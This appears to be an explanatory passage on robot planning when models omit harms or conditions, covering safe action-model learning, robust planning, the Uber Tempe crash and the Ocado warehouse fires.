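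The method turns the slack into a limit on each decision. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected task reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. To reduce the penalty, the planner may choose only from the actions

A₂(s) = { a : maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ }

The discount factor γ makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. If no decision gives up more than (1 − γ)δ, the discounted losses add up to at most δ, the user's limit. But this per-decision rule is stricter than the limit itself. With γ at 0.95, the value in the group's tests, the detour round the rug needs a slack of about 2.5 in discounted time, which allows a loss of about 0.12 per decision. The first sideways push alone loses about 1.3, so a planner that applied the rule literally would reject the detour until the user raised the slack to about 26. For a detour like this, it makes more sense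 to apply the limit to the whole route.

### What the tests found

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks, using five 15-by-15 grids for each. In the box-pushing task, every action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface did severe damage, with a penalty of 10, and over another did mild damage, with a penalty of 5. In the driving task, each square counted 2 against the car at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle added a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise.

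The type of feedback made a large difference. Corrections needed the fewest examples, but a person has to watch the robot constantly and replace each bad action with a better one. Asking about randomly chosen actions also reduced the damage substantially after 500 questions, whether the answer was an exact penalty or a strict yes or no. When a lenient supervisor objected only to severe damage, the robot did not learn about mild damage. More demonstrations did not always help, because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never went.

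More slack generally reduced the damage. The team varied it from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum and found only small differences in the cost of the main task. When every route did some damage, they set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict yes-or-no feedback then did worse, because the robot could not learn from it which damage was milder. If a rug covers the entire floor, changing the route can't help, so somebody has to move the rug or cover it.

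The team also repeated the tests without the features that determined the damage. The box-pushing robot learned only from whether it was pushing, and the car only from its speed. Performance fell in both tasks, which is consistent with the rug calculation. The method can therefore supply a missing penalty, but it needs a model that already has the right features. It also assumes that the damage is immediate, happens every time and does not prevent the robot from finishing.

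Saisubramanian and colleagues do not recommend the method for safety-critical harms. It puts the task first, so if every route within the slack endangers someone, the robot still takes one. They suggest that in such cases avoiding harm may have to come before the task. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) addresses planning in which the order of priorities depends on the context. A warehouse robot might, for instance, put delivery first in an empty aisle and safety first near people.

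### Harm that no single robot causes

A harmful effect can be missing from every warehouse robot's model even though each model describes its own robot correctly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot leaves enough room for a person to pass, but several at once block the corridor. No robot's model includes this blockage, because it results from the robots' combined actions.

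Their system first lets each robot plan its own task. A central monitor then calculates a joint penalty R for the combined plans, and a second program divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. It calculates, for robot i,

bᵢ = ½ (R_max + ε + R − Rᵢ)

where R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and Rᵢ is the lowest penalty that would result if robot i alone had a different load. Each robot's share of R is its bᵢ divided by the sum of all the bᵢ.

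For example, let the penalty be 0 with at most one large shelf in the corridor, 10 with two and 20 with three. Two robots have large shelves and a third has a small one. If either of the first two had a small shelf instead, the penalty would drop to 0, so each gets b = ½(20 + 10 − 0) = 15. If the third robot had a large shelf instead, the penalty would rise to 20, so it gets b = ½(20 + 10 − 20) = 5. Their shares of the penalty of 10 are about 4.3, 4.3 and 1.4. Each robot then plans again, giving its task priority over reducing its share of the penalty.

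The shares allow the robots to plan separately, which keeps the computation manageable in a large fleet. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that the approach reduced side effects in simulation and with small mobile robots, even though only some of the robots had to change their plans. But the monitor must start with a model of the joint harm, which comes from its designers or from human feedback. If nobody has noticed that people can't get through the corridor, the monitor has no penalty to divide among the robots.

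### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The design of the car's software did not allow for this behaviour. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

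The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
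|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

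After most changes of class, the software treated her as a stationary object again. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software gave her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the road. It never predicted that she would cross it. At 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into its lane for that to work.

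The car's braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits on deceleration (7 metres per second squared) and on how quickly deceleration could increase. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which is the distance it covers at that speed in a little over two seconds. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have left enough room.

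The software failed in at least two separate ways. The unstable classification was a failure of perception, which a better planning model would not have fixed. The discarded positions and the missing goal were faults in how the software predicted movement. Its model had a class for pedestrians but gave them no explicit goal away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing there only from the steady movement of an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

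Test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, the company's training course covered them, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The omission therefore reflects how the company managed known limitations more than the difficulty of foreseeing everything.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She failed to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The board listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against their growing complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside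 a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

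After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and stopped in time.

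## Planning when the possible gaps can be listed

Developers sometimes know where a model may be wrong before the gap causes harm, as Uber did with jaywalkers. They can mark the doubtful conditions in the model and have the planner look for a plan that works whether or not those conditions are real. If recordings of successful runs are available, an algorithm can instead treat every condition as necessary until it finds a recorded run that succeeded without it.

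### Marking the doubtful parts

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let a designer list possible preconditions and effects alongside the definite ones. In their example, a robot carries balls between rooms with a gripper that may have a fault. A faulty gripper can lift only light balls, so the designer adds `(light ?b)` to the `pick-up` action as a possible precondition. If the designer also suspects that the gripper hasn't been cleaned, they add `(dirty ?b)` as a possible effect. In the shelf model, a designer who suspects that the lift motor stalls under overloaded shelves would add `(light ?s)` to `pick` as a possible precondition.

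Each mark is either real or not, so a model with K marks stands for 2ᴷ complete models, and the method assumes that one of them is correct. The designer gives each mark a weight, which is the estimated probability that it is real. The default is one half. Nguyen and colleagues treat the marks as independent, so the probability of a complete model is the product of the weights of its real marks and, for each mark that is not real, one minus the weight. The robustness of a plan π is then the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

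R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the complete models Dᵢ in which π succeeds

They illustrate this with a plan of two actions and three marks, written in abstract symbols. In a warehouse, it could describe a robot that is standing under a shelf with a partly charged battery and has to raise the shelf. The plan is to try a fast lift and then a slow lift. The fast lift raises the shelf but may need a full battery. The slow lift may raise the shelf and may use up a full battery. If an action's preconditions are false, nothing happens and the robot goes on to the next action.

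| Fast lift needs a full battery | Slow lift raises the shelf | Slow lift uses up a full battery | Plan | Probability with equal weights | Probability with the first mark at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
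| No | Yes | No | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| No | No | Yes | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| No | No | No | Succeeds | 0.125 | 0.025 |

The plan fails only if the fast lift needs a full battery and the slow lift does not work. With equal weights it succeeds in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 0.75. If the designer thinks it 90% likely that the fast lift needs a full battery, the robustness falls to 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.55. The third mark makes no difference, because the battery is not full to begin with. In general, the robustness is 1 − w(1 − v), where w is the weight given to the fast lift needing a full battery and v is the weight given to the slow lift working. The result therefore depends directly on the designer's estimates, which may rest on little evidence.

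It also depends on what happens after a failure. If one failed action ends the plan, only the last four models count as successes, and the two figures drop to 0.5 and 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues let the plan continue after a failure because otherwise a planner could never add a backup action. Their rule suits a motor that stalls harmlessly, but not a shelf that tips over during the first attempt.

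### Why trying again does not help

A robustness of 0.75 means there is a 75% chance that the plan always works, not that it works three times out of four. Only one of the eight models is real, and in that model the plan either always works or never does. If 100 identical robots follow the plan from the same starting conditions, there is a 25% chance that all 100 fail.

Trying again makes sense when failures are random, as with the robot whose wheels slip one time in ten. But if there is a 50% chance that the fast lift needs a full battery, ten attempts have the same 50% chance of success as one. To improve those odds, the planner has to add an action that relies on a different assumption, such as the slow lift.

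Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a delivery problem in which two cities must each send three heavy containers to the other. Robots load the containers onto trucks, but each manufacturer's robots have a 70% chance of being unable to lift them. If a manufacturer's robot can't lift them in one city, its robot in the other city can't either. A plan is more robust if it uses robots from more manufacturers. With k manufacturers, the probability that at least one type of robot works is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% for one manufacturer and 83% for five.

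### Using a probabilistic planner

To find such plans, the group translated the task into conformant probabilistic planning. The starting state in these problems is uncertain, and the planner must find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without any observations during execution.

The translation turns doubt about the model into doubt about the starting state. Each mark becomes a hidden fact, such as "`pick-up` requires a light ball", which is true or false from the start and cannot be changed by any action. A marked action becomes a list of conditional effects, one for each combination of true and false values for its marks. The `pick-up` action, with one possible precondition and one possible effect, has four such conditional effects. The planner starts from 2ᴷ possible states, each with the probability of the model it represents. Nguyen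 and colleagues proved that a plan reaches the goal with probability at least ρ in the translated problem exactly when its robustness in the original problem is at least ρ.

They ran an existing planner, Probabilistic-FF, on the translated problems with a 15-minute limit, raising the required robustness in steps of 0.1. The table shows the highest level the planner met in the delivery problem.

| Manufacturers | Complete models | Best possible robustness | Requirement met | Actions in the plan | Planning time in seconds |
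|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 32 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 42 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 50 | 108.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 58 | 253.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 66 | 550.9 |

The plans became longer because each extra robot had to travel from the airport to the containers. Some were longer than necessary because the planner ignored action costs. At a required robustness of 0.4, it used robots from all five manufacturers, although two would have been enough.

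Planning time roughly doubled with each of the last two marks, and five marks are very few for a real warehouse model. In a second test, in which satellites had to take pictures with possibly faulty lenses, the planner ran out of time with five marks and a required robustness of 0.7, although a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. An action with ten marks would need 1,024 conditional effects. The difficulty extends beyond this translation. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) showed in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* that even calculating the robustness of a finished plan is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

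A planner can avoid much of this work by estimating robustness instead of computing it exactly. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) derives lower and upper bounds on robustness and uses them to guide a partly random search. In most of the domains tested, the resulting planner, PISA, produced better plans in less time than a leading planner for incomplete models. The 2017 paper reports that PISA handles much larger problems than the translation, and adds a version that also learns from records of past successful plans.

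### Counting reasons for failure

A few faults often account for most of the models in which a plan fails. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, used this in a planner called DeFault, which counts explanations of failure rather than whole models. They give an example of a three-step plan with five marks, and hence 32 complete models. The plan fails in 26 of them, but three explanations cover every failure:

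- The first action needs a fact that is false at the start.
- The first action deletes a fact that the second one needs.
- The second action deletes a certain fact and the third one needs it.

Each explanation is a minimal set of marks that would together break the plan, or what logicians call a prime implicant. While searching, DeFault labels every fact and action with the combinations of marks that would make it fail, and passes these labels on to later steps. It compares two plans by counting first their explanations with a single mark, then those with two, and so on, because a single mark breaks the plan in half of all the models and a given pair in only a quarter. To save time, DeFault can ignore explanations with more marks than a set limit of one, two or three. Its search still relies mainly on an estimate of how many actions remain, because in informal trials a search led by failure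 counts handled far fewer problems.

Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on problems with up to about 10,000 marks. The problems included a modular printer whose documentation does not list all the paper sizes its parts accept, and a grid world in which trolls under the bridges may take the traveller's treasure.

| Planning method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ignore the marks and hope for the best | 1,751 |
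| Count explanations with one mark | 1,075 |
| Count explanations with up to two marks | 1,081 |
| Count explanations with up to three marks | 1,056 |
| Count whole models | 1,005 |
| Translate for a conformant probabilistic planner | 232 |

The one-mark version found a more robust plan than the optimistic planner in 629 problems and a less robust one in 155. Taking the marks into account therefore usually improved the plan, but it also left many more problems without any plan. Compared with the version that counted whole models, the one-mark version found a more robust plan in 208 problems and a less robust one in 189. Counting explanations instead of whole models mainly saved time and solved a few more problems. As the number of marks increased, the simplest explanations tended to work best, probably because longer ones took too long to work out.

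Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that carries out DeFault's plans and learns by comparing the state before and after each action. If the state changed, the action succeeded, so any possible precondition that was false at the time cannot be real. A possible effect is real if it has just appeared, and not real if it should have appeared but did not. If nothing changed, Goalie records that either the action had no visible effect or at least one of its unmet possible preconditions is real. It makes a new plan once it can prove that an earlier action failed or that the next one will.

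In simulation, Goalie generally needed fewer new plans with DeFault than with the optimistic planner, and it took fewer actions in problems of around 100 steps or more. Total time was about the same for short problems. In runs longer than ten seconds, the optimistic planner was often faster, sometimes by a factor of ten, although DeFault was faster in several difficult cases. Fewer failed actions may be worth the extra computing time for a warehouse robot that can plan while it waits at a charger.

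Goalie tries actions that may fail, since it has no other way to learn about them. Weber's (2011) thesis on the agent lists the options as ignoring the gaps, planning around them, asking an expert, or learning by trial and error. Trial and error is acceptable when the worst outcome is a stalled motor, but it is a poor choice when a failed action could injure someone, such as by tipping over a shelf.

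### Learning only from successful runs

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered robots for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The planner has no description of its actions, only recordings of successful runs, which might come from a human operator controlling the robot. Their method infers cautious preconditions and effects from these recordings and gives them to an ordinary planner.

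Their original version learns a separate rule for every combination of objects, so watching robot `r1` lift shelf `s7` would teach it nothing about robot `r2` and shelf `s3`. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, removed this restriction with an algorithm called SAM (Safe Action Model) learning, which produces one rule for all robots and shelves. For each action, SAM does the following:

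1. It starts with every literal as a precondition and with no effects. A literal is a fact or its negation, such as `(empty ?r)` or `(not (empty ?r))`.
2. For each recorded use of the action, it removes every precondition that was false beforehand. The action succeeded without it, so it can't be necessary.
3. It adds as an effect every literal that was false before the action and true afterwards.

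Suppose a warehouse records eight features whenever a robot picks up a shelf. Four are already in the shelf model: `robot-at`, `shelf-at`, `empty` and `carrying`. The other four are whether the shelf is light enough for the motor (`light`), whether the battery is more than half full (`charged`), whether the floor is dry (`dry`) and whether it is daytime (`day-shift`). With their negations, these eight features make 16 literals. At first, `pick` requires all 16, so no robot could perform it.

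| Recorded `pick` | Situation beforehand | Literals removed | Preconditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r1` lifts `s7` | Light shelf, charged battery, dry floor, day shift | The eight that were false, such as `(not (light ?s))` | 8 |
| `r2` lifts `s3` | As before, but the battery is low | `(charged ?r)` | 7 |
| `r1` lifts `s9` | As in the first case, but the floor is wet | `(dry ?l)` | 6 |

After three recordings, `pick` requires the robot and shelf to be in the same place, the robot to be empty and not carrying this shelf, the shelf to be light, and the shift to be the day shift. All three recordings show the same effects: the robot is carrying the shelf, the robot is no longer empty, and the shelf is no longer at its old location.

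The weight limit that the hand-written model lacked is now a precondition, although nobody identified overloading as a danger or recorded a motor stalling. The algorithm included it because no one has recorded a robot lifting an overloaded shelf. It also included the day shift, because no one has recorded a lift outside those hours. The algorithm can't determine which of the two conditions matters, so it keeps both.

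### What the guarantee covers

Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action, the action is possible in reality and leads to the predicted state. SAM learns models that are safe in this sense. It removes a precondition only when a successful action has shown it to be unnecessary, so every real precondition stays in the model. It can miss a real effect only if that effect was already true before every recorded use of the action. The model then keeps that effect as a precondition, so it will be true before and after any use the model allows. Every plan made with the learned model therefore works in reality. Stern and Juba's model is also the least restrictive safe model that the recordings can justify, and Juba and colleagues show that the same is true of their version.

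"Safe" here means only that the plan will go as predicted. If the features include wet floors and a recording shows a shelf dripping, the planner can predict the puddle, but someone still has to specify that puddles are bad.

The proof assumes that the recordings show every feature correctly, that each action has the same result whenever its preconditions hold, and that every precondition is a plain list of literals. In the basic version, the objects that an action involves must all be different. A precondition can refer only to those objects, so a second robot parked under the shelf could not count as an obstacle unless it were one of the action's parameters. Juba and colleagues consider the assumptions about sensing and predictable effects reasonable in video games and in places with reliable sensors, "such as warehouses designed to be navigated by robots". These assumptions are much less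 reasonable on city streets.

Sensor errors are a serious problem for this method. If a scale once reports a light shelf as overloaded and the robot lifts it, SAM removes the weight limit and never restores it. Juba and colleagues believe they could extend the algorithm to handle random errors if the error rates were known or were the same for every feature, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between features, and the environment is itself unpredictable, they think a safe model is probably impossible to learn, because a real precondition with a bad sensor looks the same as a coincidence.

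### How many recordings it takes

A cautious model rules out some tasks that the robot could do. The robot in the example won't pick up a shelf at night, even though nothing prevents it. With no recordings, it wouldn't attempt any task. It can't correct the mistake itself, because it never tries an action that its model rules out. Someone else has to supply a recording of a successful pick on the night shift.

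The number of recordings determines how often this happens. Suppose that the recorded tasks and the future tasks come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will be unable to solve at most a fraction ε of the solvable tasks if the number of recorded runs m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × L + ln(1/δ))

Here L is the total number of ways in which the model's features can apply to the parameters of its actions. In a delivery example with three actions, L is 6, so 324 runs are enough for ε = δ = 5%. A model with only `pick` and the eight features would have an L of 8 and a bound of 412 runs. Each further feature of this kind adds about 44 runs. That is a modest increase for recording a feature that might matter, and much better than doubling the number of complete models, as each extra mark does.

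The assumption about the distribution affects only how many tasks the robot refuses. If a company moves the robot to a floor with different traffic, the robot may refuse more tasks, but its plans remain valid as long as its actions work the same way there.

In practice SAM often needs far fewer runs. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve standard planning domains, and it recovered the exact model from one run in eleven of them and from two runs in the twelfth. It never needed more recorded actions than FAMA, an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee. In a puzzle with two robots on a tiled floor, SAM needed 16 actions and FAMA needed 52. But these domains have at most ten predicates, and the tests used error-free recordings from simulations. Real recordings are likely to contain more coincidences like the day shift.

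A refusal also leaves a supervisor unsure whether the task is impossible or the model is too cautious. Stern and Juba give a formula for the probability of each. If 90% of tasks are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those, it will refuse 14.5% of all tasks, and about 31% of the refusals will be wrong.

### Less cautious and more expressive versions

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, handle this uncertainty with two models. The pessimistic model contains every precondition that might be real, as in SAM, so plans made with it always work. The optimistic model contains as few preconditions as the evidence permits, so if no plan exists under it, none exists at all. For a pick on the night shift, the planner finds a plan with the optimistic model but not with the pessimistic one, so the supervisor knows that the robot lacks evidence and that a test might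 be worthwhile.

The method also learns from failures. Suppose a robot fails to lift an overloaded shelf during the day, while every other remaining precondition is true. The weight limit must then be a real precondition, so the method adds it to the optimistic model. With enough examples, the two models converge on the true one.

Other versions can safely learn more kinds of actions. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, by Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023), covers actions with numerical conditions, such as a minimum battery charge. Their first algorithm, N-SAM, does not allow an action until it has recordings from at least n + 1 sufficiently different states, where n is the number of numerical variables. An improved version, N-SAM*, allows an action in at least some states after a single recording and keeps the safety guarantee. The group proved that no safe algorithm can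 make better use of the same recordings.

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, by Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), covers effects that occur only in certain circumstances, such as a lifted bottle spilling only if it is open. The designer has to set a limit on how many facts can combine to trigger an effect. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with this limit, and the group proved that this is true of every algorithm with the same guarantee. They name autonomous vehicles among the applications in which failures are unacceptable or very costly, but they tested the algorithm on six standard planning domains. Effects on the road can depend on many circumstances at once, and the method needs the most data in such cases. Researchers have also developed versions for random effects and for states that the robot can only partly observe.

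### Conditions the model has no word for

Both approaches need a vocabulary that already contains the missing condition. If the warehouse did not record whether shelves were light, the same three observations would produce a `pick` action without a weight limit, and the robot would try to lift overloaded shelves. The safety proof would not apply, because it assumes that the recorded features include everything the real preconditions depend on. Marks have the same limitation. In a later version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues state that any fact missing from an action's lists of possible preconditions and effects plays no part in that action. A plan can therefore have a robustness of 1 and still fail because of something nobody listed.

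Sharma and colleagues, who described the robot that hands over hot printed parts, leave less work to the designer. Their algorithm infers a set of candidate models from human demonstrations and then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. The designer does not have to suspect that temperature matters, but someone has to demonstrate cooling the part before handing it over. Without such a demonstration, the robot would need another way to invent a new object or state feature.

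## Restricting the workplace or the road to what the model covers

A company can keep a condition that is missing from the model out of the robot's surroundings instead of adding it to the model. A model without people in it works on a floor fenced off from people, and a `pick` action without a weight limit works if someone weighs every shelf first. The robot's plans then depend on someone maintaining the fence and the scales.

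### A floor built for robots

Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, designed the robots that lift and carry shelves on Amazon's storage floors. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) contrasted them with planetary rovers, which must handle unknown terrain. Kiva's robots worked in a "controlled, known environment", which made the design problem much simpler and the product affordable. A team of 13 people wrote most of the software, and many of the AI techniques came straight from textbooks.

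The warehouse floor is a grid of cells, with shelves in the middle and workstations around the edge. Enright and Wurman (2011) explain in *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* that a robot estimates its position from its own movement and corrects the estimate with a camera that reads markers on the floor. As long as the camera can read the markers, the planner can treat each robot as being in one known cell and doesn't need the belief calculations of a POMDP.

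| Restriction | What the model can leave out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Markers on the floor | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Dirt covers a marker |
| Standard shelves | The shape of each load | An item slips off a shelf |
| A fence | People and forklifts | A worker has to go in to fetch the item |
| Cells that staff can close | The reason for a closure | Nobody closes the cell |

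In one customer's warehouse, an electrician had to drive a large cherry picker onto the floor to reach the rafters. The staff closed off an area in Kiva's software, the robots drove around it, and orders continued to go out. The software only had to represent the closed cells, not the cherry picker, much like the fact `(blocked aisle)` in the shelf model. This worked because the staff knew about the cherry picker beforehand and the floor had other routes.

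Kiva's software assigned jobs centrally, while a separate program for each robot planned its route. According to Amazon, a central controller now assigns each robot on its fenced floors a path of stickers to follow. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes robots following codes on the floor of Amazon's warehouse in Kent in 2026.

### Keeping the order when the timing slips

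Even on a tidy floor, robots fall behind schedule because a wheel slips or a worker takes longer than usual to pick an item. One way to absorb such delays is to keep the planned order in which robots use each cell but let the times change.

Suppose robot A has to cross a junction from west to east and robot B from south to north. Each move takes one second, and in the plan, A goes first. But A starts two seconds late.

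| Move | Planned time (seconds) | B follows the clock | B follows the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters the junction | 0–1 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| A leaves to the east | 1–2 | Collision | 3–4 |
| B enters the junction | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| B leaves to the north | 3–4 | Collision | 5–6 |

If B follows the clock, both robots enter the junction at the same moment. To prevent this, the fleet software converts the plan into an action dependency graph before the robots set off. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) defines this as a graph in which each node is a move and each arrow means that one move must finish before another begins. The example needs three arrows, because each robot must enter the junction before leaving it, and A must leave before B enters. B therefore waits until A reports reaching the east side, and both robots finish two seconds late. If B had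 been late instead, A would have kept to its schedule, because none of A's moves depends on B.

The fleet would jam if A were waiting for B at one junction while B was waiting for A at another. *CREST* (2026), which deals with robots that rearrange shelves, shows that this can't happen if the plan leaves every cell empty for at least one time step between uses. Each move then depends only on moves scheduled before it, so no circle of dependencies can form, and the earliest unfinished move in the schedule can always begin.

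*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that the scheme keeps robots from colliding under any delay, "as long as the delay is finite". The scheme can waste time, since B would wait an hour for a broken-down A even if the junction were empty. The 2020 method addresses this by revising the order while the robots are moving. These research papers do not establish how Amazon's controller handles delays.

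### A dropped item and a person on the floor

Suppose a carton slides off A's shelf in the junction. A reaches the east side and reports its move complete, so the graph allows B to drive into the carton. The proof is still correct, because it covers only collisions between robots. If A instead runs over the carton and stops there, the delay is no longer finite. B waits until a person intervenes, and so does every robot waiting for B.

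Such events are routine. *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers* (Stinson, 2019), a thesis based on six months at Amazon Robotics, describes shelves whose goods are held in by thin elastic bands. Products often slip out, and some burst. The robots' wheels then spread the spill across the floor, where it can disable more robots. The robots' cameras detect objects in their path, and the staff's monitoring app shows where each object was found, but it does not show items that no robot has detected.

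Fixing a problem can disrupt the floor more than the problem did. To reach a stopped robot in the middle of the storage area, a worker has to close a path of cells from the edge, including some of the busiest lanes. Stinson describes two workers who came in from opposite sides and met in the middle. Their closed paths cut the floor in half and trapped robots on either side.

To measure the effect, Stinson simulated four warehouses with closures taken from real records and compared each with the same warehouse running without faults. About 600 runs produced 300 usable results. The loss of output fitted the formula

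loss = 2.1% + 1.42 × T + 0.72 × Q

where T is the percentage of travel cells blocked and Q is the percentage of cells blocked in the queues for workstations. With 4% of travel cells and 5% of queue cells blocked, the predicted loss is about 11%. The formula accounted for 69% of the variation between simulations. On real floors, a score built from the same two percentages accounted for only 24% of the variation in the idle time that Amazon put down to floor problems. Stinson also disguised the data and adjusted the formulas to protect Amazon's secrets, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

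The model also has to change when a worker enters the fenced area. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon worker in Connecticut who went in to pick up fallen toys or clear traffic jams. Her belt sent a signal that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change course. Amazon describes a later vest that marks an access path around the wearer for robots to avoid. The belt lets the fleet software represent a person, but only one who is wearing it. Other safeguards are needed in case a belt fails or an intruder enters. TechCrunch quotes an Amazon Robotics executive who listed training, physical barriers, process controls and systems on board the robots.

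These visits take up little of a warehouse's working day but account for much of the danger. The Week's *Amazon creates ‘anti-robot vests’ to protect workers from droid collisions* reports that, according to the US Department of Labor, most accidents between people and robots happen in "non-routine operating conditions" such as maintenance or fetching a dropped item. With a fence, people and robots meet less often, but the remaining meetings tend to happen when something has already gone wrong.

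### The fires at Ocado's warehouses

Ocado, a British online grocer, shuts people out more completely. At its warehouse in Andover, robots drove on top of two grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high, with the groceries stored underneath. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) notes that the grids "were not designed for human access" and that, to protect the food, the building had no openings high up.

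At 1:41 one morning in February 2019, an electrical arc at a charging point set fire to a robot in Ocado's Andover warehouse. The air-sampling system failed to detect the fire, and an engineer saw it at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire started. It burned for four days and destroyed the building, and Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

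The fire had an electrical cause, and a failed detector and the staff's decisions let it grow. The fire service did not blame the robots' planning software, but the layout that suited the robots made the fire hard to fight, because it burned deep inside densely packed stock that firefighters could not reach. In a conventional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service concluded in *Ocado Fire February 2019* (2019) that, given the earlier delays, no firefighting effort could have saved the building.

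Some firefighters said robots kept moving around them on the grid, according to The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters*. A fleet whose model includes neither fire nor firefighters will not interrupt its deliveries for either, so a separate alarm or a person has to stop it.

The second fire, at Erith in south-east London in July 2021, began on the grid itself. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots. Around 800 staff had left before the firefighters arrived, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports no injuries. About 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, but it damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days after the fire began. Ocado credited fire protection it had added after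 Andover.

Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided. A robot may have misreported its position or failed to brake, or the traffic software may have had a fault, and each would need a different repair. The collision shows that planning to keep robots apart is not enough on its own. The protection that limited the damage at Erith did not depend on correctly predicting how a fire might start.

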